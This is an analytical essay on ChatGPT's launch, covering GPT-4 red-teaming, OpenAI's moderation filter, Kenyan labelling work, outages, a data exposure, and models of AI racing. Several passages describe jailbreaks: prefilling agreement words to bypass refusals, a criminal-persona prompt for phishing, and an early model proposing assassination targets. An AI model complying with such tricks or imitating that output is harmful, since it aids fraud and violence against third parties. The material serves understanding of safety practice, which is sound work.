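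OpenAI also held GPT-4 back because, as it wrote in the system card, it was worried about companies racing each other and lowering their safety standards. It asked forecasters how the details of the launch might affect this, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI added that it had learned from "recent deployments" that a quiet launch may not help much when a new ability is easy for people to use. That description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not name it.

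### Nathan Labenz's account

Nathan Labenz, one of the outside testers, thought the GPT-4 red-team programme was poor, at least early on. He co-founded Waymark, a start-up that makes video advertisements from text. He got access to GPT-4 as a customer in the second half of 2022, asked to join the red team, and dropped his other work to test the model for two months. He told the story on his podcast in November 2023, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, replayed it in an interview with him.

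According to Labenz, the red team was small and not very active, and for a while he wrote about half the messages in its discussion channel. Many of the testers were accomplished in their fields but did not know how to get good results from a language model. OpenAI's staff gave them little guidance and told them not to run standard benchmarks.

The first version Nathan Labenz tested was trained only to be helpful, and it would do anything he asked. When he played an extremist who wanted to slow down AI, the model eventually proposed assassinations and named targets. This helps clarify Agarwal's remark that ChatGPT "automatically" learned to refuse through training on human preferences. ChatGPT learned to refuse because its raters favoured refusals. If raters reward only helpfulness, the same method produces a model that helps with everything. An earlier episode of The Cognitive Revolution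 podcast, *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, summarised his conclusion as a warning that models trained with a naive form of RLHF are dangerous.

OpenAI then sent the testers a "Safety" edition that was supposed to refuse harmful requests. Labenz found that it refused only the most direct ones. If he ended his prompt with a few words of agreement, as though the model had already begun to answer, it complied. He says OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce this, so he sent them screenshots.

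He asked whether OpenAI had a plan to get the model under control before releasing it, and the staff said they could not discuss it. On the advice of friends in the field, he took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not tried it. Soon afterwards, OpenAI removed him from the programme for talking to people about the model.

This account rests on Labenz's recollection of events a year earlier, and he admits that his memory of the conversation with the director may have changed with retelling. But he had little to gain from attacking OpenAI, which supplied his company and featured it on its website. He says he kept quiet for a year partly to protect that relationship. Many of the other testers Murgia interviewed thought the safety assessment had been rigorous, and some had watched the model's answers become much safer over the months. Both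 accounts could be true if Labenz saw the programme near the start, when it was at its weakest, and he now thinks this is at least partly what happened.

His view of OpenAI improved on the day it launched ChatGPT. He had kept his red-team prompts and tried them on the new chatbot straight away. People were already finding many ways around its safeguards, but he thought it was "hugely better" than even the Safety edition, because breaking it now took some effort and creativity. He also approved of OpenAI's decision to use the weaker GPT-3.5 to introduce the public to chatbots and to try out its safety methods before releasing GPT-4. He wrote to the company to say so.

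That is useful evidence because Labenz was an outsider with reason to be sceptical, and he had written his prompts before ChatGPT came out. But he was comparing two different models, and he did not say how many prompts failed. OpenAI also had not fixed everything he reported. One of his prompts, which asked GPT-4 to play a criminal tricking someone into revealing their mother's maiden name, still worked unchanged on the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March and June 2023.

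### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI published no system card for ChatGPT, and its launch post listed the model's limitations but gave no test results. The company wrote that RLHF had brought "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". Schulman later said only that ChatGPT had seemed "a bit" better than other models. Without the figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether these statements conflict, because OpenAI may have been comparing ChatGPT with a model without RLHF, while Schulman was comparing it with models that included InstructGPT.

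The public record also does not include the names of the outside groups, the prompts they used, the faults they found, the faults OpenAI fixed before the launch, or the results that would have led OpenAI to delay it. Readers therefore cannot use the original tests to check the third premise of OpenAI's argument, that ChatGPT's answers were no worse than GPT-3.5's.

OpenAI had published such a document in April 2022, on the risks and limitations of its image generator, DALL-E 2, and later cited it in the GPT-4 system card as an example of using outside expertise for testing. It did not prepare one for ChatGPT, probably because it regarded the chatbot as a small variation on an existing model and had so little time.

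### Problems that appear only in use

Leike responded to the suggestion that OpenAI should have tested more by saying that it is very difficult to foresee the real safety problems of such a system before people use it. He thought developers should still deal with the problems they could anticipate, but he put much of the emphasis on watching what users did and reacting. In its launch post, OpenAI asked users to report harmful answers, especially ones that could come up without anyone trying to cause them, and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits. Mark Chen went further on OpenAI's podcast in 2025, saying that user feedback had become an integral part of safety and that the company could always reverse a change that went wrong.

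Several outside testers agreed with part of this. Röttger told Smith that unknown risks would emerge as more people adopted these models. Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could help criminals, told Murgia that systems behave differently "once they're actually in use". She concluded that testing had to continue after release and that there should be a public register of incidents. Neither argued for less testing before release.

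The first weeks after the launch provided some evidence for each side. Within days, users came up with many kinds of jailbreaks, which the team added to its training and test data. Schulman had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and he thought OpenAI could have chosen its training data better had it known. OpenAI also used answers that users had flagged as false to train GPT-4 to make fewer things up. A longer private test with 50 friends would have been a poor substitute for this public use.

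But most of the problems that followed the launch, including misuse, came from faults OpenAI already knew about. Leike said the team had known before the launch that people could jailbreak the model, and Agarwal said the team had not completely missed the jailbreaks. The launch post listed false answers and bias among the model's limitations.

At least one problem missing from that list was easy to foresee. Students were using ChatGPT for their homework within 24 hours of its launch, according to Kahn. OpenAI's red team for GPT-4 included Anna Mills, a college writing teacher who looked at whether students would learn less. Any teacher given early access to ChatGPT and asked the same question would probably have raised the homework problem on the first day.

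Agarwal gave the best evidence against the fourth premise when she told Heaven that the chatbot's popularity had made "a lot of issues that we knew existed" become critical. Tolerable faults became urgent because far more people were using the model, not because it had become worse since the tests.

OpenAI could also have learned much of this from a smaller release. Ten thousand members of the public would probably have found many of the jailbreaks, used the chatbot for homework and argued with it about politics. They would have missed some of the rare faults, but OpenAI could have dealt with the problems they found before admitting everyone else.

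## Moderation and abuse monitoring when the users arrived

When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had four safeguards against misuse: the refusals the model had learned in training, an automated filter for forbidden content, monitoring of how people used the service, and the staff who supported these measures. OpenAI had built the filter for developers who used its API, but five days after the launch, ChatGPT had a million users from the general public.

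### What each safeguard could stop

The model's refusals were unreliable. Agarwal told Heaven that it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past them. The model also had no memory of earlier conversations, so after twenty refusals a user could start a new one and try another wording without consequence, unless a system outside the model tracked the refusals.

The filter was a separate program called the Moderation API. OpenAI used it to warn users or block certain kinds of unsafe content, and expected it to miss some bad text and flag some harmless text. Users could report both kinds of error through the chat page. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, which announced the filter in August 2022, lists what it checked for: text that was sexual, hateful or violent, or that promoted self-harm. The list leaves out malware, fraud and false medical advice. Someone who wanted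 a program for stealing credit card numbers therefore mainly had to get past the model's own refusals, and Heaven mentions such a program among the worst things users got out of ChatGPT.

Monitoring could in principle catch what the filter did not cover, but only if someone had decided to look for it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a later period, when the chatbot encouraged some users' delusions or offered to help them plan a suicide. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not see how common these conversations were. The filter had covered self-harm since 2022, but it scored pieces of text rather than tracking whether a person was getting worse over several weeks. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

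### How OpenAI built the filter

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains the method OpenAI's researchers used. They replaced the last layer of a small GPT model with eight classifiers, each estimating the probability that a text belongs to one category. Five of the categories are broad: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

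Such a classifier learns from labelled examples, and examples of undesirable text were rare. In a random sample of the text passing through OpenAI's API, only 3.4% fell into any of the categories, and only 0.03% were hateful threats. Labellers working through random text would have spent nearly all their time on harmless passages. The team therefore used the current version of the filter to score a large batch of text, then picked some passages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. Labellers judged these passages, and the team retrained the filter and repeated the process. About 40% of the passages chosen this way were undesirable. For the rarest categories, the team also used GPT-3 to generate examples.

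OpenAI measured the filter by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved flagging, and recall is the share of bad texts that the filter caught. A perfect filter scores 1. On text from OpenAI's own customers, a version trained on all the available data scored 0.94 for sexual content and 0.84 for hate, but 0.64 for violence, 0.62 for self-harm and 0.45 for harassment. OpenAI left harassment out of the version it released in August while it worked on that category.

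The self-harm score depended heavily on where the training examples came from. A filter trained only on public text scored 0.06, and 69,000 artificial examples raised this to just 0.09. It reached 0.62 after the researchers added 60,000 labelled passages from real API traffic. So the filter worked best on the kind of text it had already seen, which in 2022 meant long prompts from developers, often containing worked examples. ChatGPT brought in ordinary people typing conversational messages. Judging by OpenAI's experiments, the filter would probably do worse on these messages until the company had collected and labelled enough of them.

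It was also built for English. About 5% of the training samples were in other languages, and Markov and colleagues wrote that they had not rigorously tested the filter on them because the vast majority of their traffic was English. That was reasonable for the API, but less so for a free website that anyone could join. Almost two years after the launch, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reported that the replacement improved most in languages other than English.

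### The labellers in Kenya

Some of the people who read the most disturbing text for this work were in Nairobi. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME that from November 2021 OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to a detection tool that it later built into ChatGPT, and said they had also helped it remove toxic text from training data.

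Perrigo had hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four workers, who asked for anonymity to protect their livelihoods. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and agreed to pay it $12.50 an hour. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Most were junior labellers on a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 for handling explicit material. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour.

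About three dozen people did the work, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three of them told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and some passages were longer than 1,000 words. All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental harm. One man had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They were entitled to counselling, but said sessions were rare and unhelpful because managers wanted more output.

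Sama disputed much of this. It said the quota was 70 passages per shift, pay after tax ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, and workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. It also said the $12.50 had to cover other costs, including infrastructure and team leaders. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling, and that it had understood workers could refuse any material without penalty. The payslips support Perrigo's pay figures, at least for junior staff. Sama would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts.

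In February 2022, Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a project separate from the text labelling and apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. A billing document shows that it delivered 1,400 images, some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication, and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, including the text labelling, eight months early. Managers instead told the four workers that the work was ending because TIME had just published an investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the team moved to lower-paid work without the bonus, and some lost their jobs.

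The text contracts, which ended early, had been due to run until November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. OpenAI does not name its contractors, so it may have found other labellers without disclosing it.

### The people watching

The trust-and-safety team was small, though its exact size is uncertain. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog post about Hao's *Empire of AI*, puts it at "barely a dozen people" when ChatGPT took off. This figure is second-hand and gives no job titles, so it is only a rough estimate. Hao and Warzel had also described an "already small" trust-and-safety staff in The Atlantic, but Hao wrote both the article and the book, so the agreement adds little evidence. *Safety and Research were Sacrificed for Profit under Altman*, a forum post by sculd, quotes a passage saying that OpenAI reassigned some of this staff from other kinds of abuse to work on a single problem. The strain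 was growing, and some employees struggled with their mental health.

A dozen people could have read only a fraction of the suspicious messages. If each of the first million users sent one message a day, and 3.4% of the messages fell into the filter's categories, as in the API sample, there would be 34,000 suspicious messages a day. Twelve people doing nothing else would get through 3,000 at 250 passages per shift, the highest quota the Kenyan workers described. A team five times as large would get through fewer than half.

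Software therefore had to make nearly all the decisions, whatever the size of the team. The staff shortage mattered more for work such as building better detection tools, investigating groups of linked accounts and deciding which new kinds of abuse to look for. Intelligibberish, again summarising Hao, says OpenAI launched new products faster than it could build systems to monitor them.

### Too few processors

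Within five days, sign-ups reached ten times the highest bet in the staff betting pool. ChatGPT had an engineering team of 30 at launch, according to LeadDev's *How OpenAI fought off security threats and GPU shortages to scale ChatGPT* (2023), which reports a talk by Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager at OpenAI.

Morikawa's main problem was a shortage of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run large language models. OpenAI could not buy enough of them because the whole industry was short. It was also hard to predict how much work a given number of users would create. Summarising an essay involves a long input and a short output, while writing one involves the reverse, and the two tasks put different demands on a chip. Bottlenecks kept appearing in new places without a pattern. Morikawa said ChatGPT would have grown even faster if OpenAI had not had to limit its use.

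A shortage of chips unintentionally slowed the launch, but it limited use only to what the available chips could support, which may still have been far more than the staff could monitor.

Other parts of the system failed as OpenAI expanded it. OpenAI's *Outage on multiple models* (2023) records a failure on 23 February that took almost three hours to resolve. ChatGPT was still running poorly after API traffic had begun to recover. On 15 March, most likely of the same year, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new cluster of Redis, a system for storing data that a website needs quickly. The cluster's connection limit was set incorrectly, and several rounds of checks had missed the error because none used enough connections to reach the limit.

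The outages took up engineers' time, and a team of 30 had little to spare, though being offline did not in itself make the chatbot easier to abuse. Morikawa acknowledged that staying small had left OpenAI with a lot of technical debt, meaning quick solutions in the code that engineers would later have to fix.

### Learning from the worst examples

In the weeks after the launch, Agarwal and her colleagues collected some of the most terrible outputs that users had found, assessed each one and discussed how to fix it. Some had gone viral on Twitter, and others came from people who contacted OpenAI quietly. The team added users' jailbreaks to its training data and also generated its own. The researchers had one chatbot write text meant to make another misbehave, then trained ChatGPT on the attacks that worked. Leike thought this would make jailbreaking much harder, but he did not know whether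 it would ever end the problem.

This was a reasonable way to find embarrassing failures quickly, but it was much less likely to reveal profitable misuse. People post a chatbot's obscene song for fun, while a fraudster with a useful prompt has good reason to keep it secret. Fixes also took time, because the examples went into a future version of the model and did nothing about users who had already got an answer.

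OpenAI needed other methods for deliberate attackers. Morikawa said that if the company "flat out blocked" them, they would know at once and adapt. In one case, the security team sent a group of attackers replies about cats instead of the answers they wanted. The attackers still realized they had been caught, and one sent back suggestions for doing it better next time. The episode suggests that OpenAI could handle attackers once it had spotted them, but it doesn't show how many it missed.

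### The data exposure of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, published later that week, traced the problem to a bug in the free software library that connected its servers to Redis.

The library kept a pool of open connections and reused them. On each connection, a request went into one queue and its answer came out of another. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the next request on that connection could pick up the leftover answer. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data was of the expected type, and the server showed one user's information to another. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased cancelled requests.

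The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to strangers. For 1.2% of the paying ChatGPT subscribers active during a nine-hour window, the bug may have exposed names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their credit cards. It did not expose full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else, because someone would have had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours. It could not rule out some earlier cases.

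The bug was in code that OpenAI had not written, and the company found it, supplied a fix and published a detailed explanation within days. It also added a check that data returned from Redis belonged to the user who had requested it. But if that check had already been in place, the same bug would probably have caused errors without showing anyone another user's details.

### Italy's temporary ban

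The exposure helped prompt the first major regulatory action against ChatGPT. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante had opened an urgent investigation on its own initiative after the breach and months of press coverage, according to Liguori and Foco (2023). Associated Press (2023) reported that the order would hold "until ChatGPT respects privacy".

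Most of the Garante's objections did not concern the bug. It found that OpenAI did not tell people how their data was used, as European law requires. Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023) lists this among several possible violations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI's terms restricted the service to people over 13 but OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers. According to Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), which reprints the Garante's announcement, OpenAI had 20 days to report its steps to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Italian users regained access in late April.

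The order dealt with privacy law and offers little evidence of how well OpenAI monitored for abuse. The exception is the missing age check, which matters here because a free chatbot that could do homework was certain to attract teenagers.

### Could OpenAI have been ready?

OpenAI's best defence is that almost nobody foresaw the demand. That is a good explanation for the shortage of processors and much of the shortage of staff, since a company that expects tens of thousands of users has no reason to hire moderators for millions. OpenAI had also worked on moderation before the launch. It started collecting labels for the filter a year earlier, and by August it was offering developers a working version for free.

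However, several of the weaknesses did not depend on the number of users. With 10,000 users, ChatGPT would still have had a filter trained almost entirely on English, no age check, too little information about personal data, and no test of whether the server was returning the right person's records. A bad forecast can't excuse these weaknesses, although each would have affected far fewer people at that scale.

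OpenAI could have limited demand without predicting it, by capping sign-ups and raising the cap as its staff and servers caught up. It would probably have received less publicity, and perhaps lost the chance to be first.

By early December, OpenAI knew how popular ChatGPT was and could no longer say that the demand had surprised it, yet by the middle of March it had added a paid version and released GPT-4. Many members of the alignment team were uncomfortable with how quickly GPT-4 came out and spread into other products, and thought their own safety work had been insufficient, according to The Atlantic's article as quoted by sculd. Hao told Hendrix that the company was divided. ChatGPT's success had convinced the commercial side to launch more products, while abusive and unexpected uses had convinced the other side that it had been right to want to slow down. The alignment team members belonged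 to one side of this argument, but their complaints still carry some weight as a judgement of the months after the launch.

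## How one popular product put rivals under time pressure

ChatGPT's growth strained OpenAI's servers and surprised its competitors. Several had comparable language models but had not hurried to offer them to the public. By March 2023 they were launching chatbots within days of each other. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, later called the competition "a race to the bottom".

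### How many people used it

According to Kahn, ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while Facebook took ten months. In December, Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had two million users. Altman thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth and asked him to delete the tweet, two people who saw the exchange told Roose for a column that Picciano reprinted.

On 1 February 2023, the Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, faster than any previous consumer application (Reuters, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years (ITIF, *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's*, 2023). On 3 February, Roose reported a much lower figure from two people with knowledge of OpenAI's numbers, who said ChatGPT had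 more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day.

UBS relied on data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic from outside. Willison (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought the 30 million figure much more reliable, because Similarweb bases its estimates on information from some browser extensions. Similarweb counted 13 million different visitors on an average day in January, each of whom must have made at least one visit, so five million daily visits can't be right for the same period.

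Timing may explain part of the gap between the 30 million and 100 million figures. Traffic more than doubled between December and January, and Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* described traffic as still accelerating when the UBS note came out. If Roose's sources were quoting numbers a few weeks old, they were already too low. Similarweb may also have counted people who opened the page but never signed in. Still, Roose's sources apparently knew the company's own figures, so 30 million is the safer number for some point in January. The 100 million figure is an outside estimate and may be much too high.

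The difference hardly mattered to rivals. Instagram had taken nearly a year to reach its first 10 million users. Kahn had reported Google's emergency response a week before either figure appeared, so the 100 million estimate can't have started the rush.

### What rivals could learn from it

Kahn compared ChatGPT to Netscape Navigator, the 1994 program through which most people discovered the internet, although web browsers had existed since 1990. In ChatGPT's first 24 hours, a software engineer had it debug his code, a food blogger got a recipe for chocolate-chip cookies, and a dermatologist asked it medical questions. With the API, a developer would have had to anticipate each of these uses and build a product for it. The chat page let users discover them on their own, which probably did more for ChatGPT's popularity than any improvement in the model.

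The launch was more alarming for competitors because the technology was not all that new, as some people at bigger technology firms pointed out when they were annoyed by the hype. If OpenAI had succeeded through a scientific breakthrough, competitors might have needed years to copy it, and a few weeks either way would not have mattered. But they lacked a popular product, and OpenAI had just shown that a company with a suitable model could put one online in two weeks. Each company could also work out that the others were in the same position.

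ChatGPT's launch also showed that the public was interested in chatbots. The failures of BlenderBot and Galactica had given companies little reason to think so.

Rivals could also conclude that people would put up with errors, since ChatGPT kept growing despite its false answers and Altman's public warnings that it was "incredibly limited" and shouldn't be relied on for anything important. This conclusion was riskier because people had forgiven a free experiment from a company that many of them had never heard of, and they might be less forgiving of a search engine they already trusted. Not everyone forgave ChatGPT, either. New York City's schools banned it, and conservatives complained that its answers leaned left.

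Finally, being first might be worth a great deal, though in early 2023 this was mostly a guess.

### When it pays to launch early

Suppose a developer has a chatbot that works but has faults. Three more months of testing would make the product better, which is worth 20 to the company, in whatever unit it uses to count money. If a rival launches first during those months, the company loses 100 in customers, publicity and investment. Let p be the developer's own estimate of the chance that this happens. The expected gain from waiting is

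20 − 100p

The expected gain from waiting is positive when p is below 20% and negative when p is above 20%. By waiting, the company expects to be 10 better off if p is 10%, but 10 worse off if p is 30%, in which case it should launch at once.

The formula does not include the rival's real plans, so a false rumour that raises p from 10% to 30% has the same effect as a true one. If OpenAI did hurry because of the rumour about Anthropic, it made no difference that Anthropic had no launch planned. A second developer that notices the first preparing to launch will also raise its own estimate of p and start preparing, which seems to confirm what the first one feared. Both may launch early even though each would have waited if it had been sure the other would wait.

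The threshold is the value of waiting divided by the harm from losing first place, and ChatGPT's success changed both numbers. If evidence of strong demand raises the harm from 100 to 200, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%. If the company also decides that the public forgives errors, and so lowers the value of further testing from 20 to 10, the threshold falls to 5%, and almost any doubt about a competitor is enough to exceed it.

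The example describes OpenAI in November 2022 better than it describes Google a month later, because by then OpenAI had already taken first place. Google had lost that position, and the damage grew with every month in which people got used to ChatGPT. A late company should launch once it would gain less from another month of testing than it would lose by staying out of the market for that month. The example still applied to the contest for second place, since none of the companies behind OpenAI knew when the others would launch.

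### A formal model of a race

Researchers had studied this kind of pressure for years before ChatGPT, mostly with far more powerful systems in mind. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

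A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. A high μ means skill matters much more than skimping on safety.

The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s either way, and the team avoids losing e. The gain from cutting safety is therefore εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams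 cut their precautions until the two are equal, which happens at

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if μ is at least en. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. The paper also gives formulas for the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
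|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The researchers were surprised that information about capabilities could make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race is dangerous. Adding teams generally increases the risk, but it can reduce it if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that has cut corners is then less likely to win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed.

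Parts of this fit what happened after ChatGPT. The number of competitors, n, rose as companies that had kept their chatbots for research began to compete. Anyone at Google or Anthropic could type the same question into ChatGPT and their own model and see how close the race was.

But the chatbot market has no finish line like the one in the model. Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's precautions, whereas any chatbot launched in 2023 could harm its users, even if it wasn't first. The larger problem is that safety in the model only slows a team down and never attracts customers. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, but when Galactica produced nonsense, only Meta was embarrassed. A company that expects to suffer for its own mistakes has a reason to be careful that the model leaves out.

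### When competition rewards caution

Three years before ChatGPT's launch, three OpenAI researchers argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) that companies invest in safety when customers can judge it and will pay for it, when courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, or when regulators set a minimum. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because these pressures are strong in their industry.

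Askell and colleagues thought all of them were weaker for AI. Customers could not easily tell how safe a system was, and even its developers could misjudge its safety. Much of the harm would fall on people who had never bought the product. Few regulations targeted AI, and companies could avoid them by moving to another country.

They described the result as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to do better by rushing. Suppose two companies each get 100 if both are careful and 40 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 110 and the careful one gets 20. Each company then does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Now suppose bad press, lawsuits or fines take 15 from any company that rushes. A company that rushes alone gets 95, and if both rush they get 25 each. A company now does better by being careful if it thinks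 its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If the penalty is 30, being careful is always better. So competition does not have to reduce safety if the penalties for a careless launch are large enough.

In early 2023, a chatbot's offensive remarks were more likely to hurt its maker than its false answers were. Anyone could recognize an offensive remark, and a screenshot could embarrass the company within hours. A false answer was harder to notice, especially for someone who had asked because they did not know. Competition therefore probably rewarded companies more for making chatbots polite than for making them accurate.

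Askell and colleagues also questioned whether being first is always an advantage. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the rules are clearer, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Kahn made a similar point about Netscape, which led the browser market only briefly.

OpenAI's lead lasted into 2025. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July of that year. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from under 400 million to nearly 800 million in the first half of the year, but that people were increasingly using different models. Executives therefore had reason to fear a lasting lead in 2023, although latecomers evidently still had room to compete.

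### Hidden progress and shared danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and keep adjusting their speed. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. When the danger is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up.

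In this model, the chatbots of 2022 fall on the low side. A false answer from ChatGPT did not destroy Google's future profits, and it might even have sent some users back to Google. So under the model, the companies had no selfish reason to hold back together, even if each had its own reasons to avoid embarrassment.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The earlier finding that information increases danger applies to a single choice, where learning that a rival is close gives a firm one more reason to cut corners. In a long contest, firms that can see each other's progress can agree to slow down and react if one of them cheats. The autumn of 2022 looks more like a long contest with hidden progress. OpenAI had GPT-4 and Anthropic had Claude,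 both unreleased, and neither company could see how close the other was to a launch, so a rumour could strongly influence their decisions.

A company that slows down alone may not achieve much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a future period in which AI speeds up its own development. Three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power they put into research. If only one lab follows the rule, the others slow only part of the way. In most versions of the calculation, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for more of the extra risk than the labs' disregard for the danger they impose on each other. However, that share partly reflects Gan's choice of inputs, because he adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs raced at a speed he had assumed.

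All of these models assume that companies calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave by having 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. Every unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players couldn't plan for the last one.

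Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but this effect is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and the researchers had not planned to test for it. Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, which was measured separately, did not predict their choices.

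A game between strangers is very different from a decision by Google's management, but it suggests that a company may take more risks after seeing a rival release a flawed product and pull ahead, even if its view of the danger has not changed.

### What investors did

Investors gave companies another reason to hurry. In January 2023, OpenAI's executives, employees and founders were selling some of their shares at a reported valuation of $29 billion, and Kahn's sources said buyers wanted far more shares than were on offer, despite the company's projected loss of $544.5 million for 2022. Each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents in computing, which Roose thought probably came to millions of dollars a week. But the company forecast revenue of $200 million in 2023 and more than $1 billion in 2024.

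Investor enthusiasm spread beyond OpenAI. By early February, Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. The share price of the media company BuzzFeed more than doubled after the announcement that it had agreed to use OpenAI's technology to write lists and quizzes.

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) examined share prices around the launch for companies that might use ChatGPT-like tools. It used GPT-3.5 to judge whether a worker with such tools could do each of 19,265 job tasks in half the time, then combined the answers with workforce data to rank US companies by how much of their staff's work was exposed. In the two weeks after the launch, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed fifth by more than 0.4 percentage points a day. By the end of March, the cumulative gap had grown to over 9%.

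The gap also appeared among companies in the same industry, so a two-week rise in technology shares does not fully explain it. Some industries, including finance and transport, lost value, perhaps because investors expected new competitors. Prices took several weeks to adjust, which is consistent with investors reacting to ChatGPT's spread as well as its release.

This is good evidence that investors thought the technology would matter across much of the economy. It is weaker evidence of pressure on AI developers, because a company could rank high without making any AI. In a later version of the paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues reported that the effect was distinct from companies' exposure to AI through their own products.

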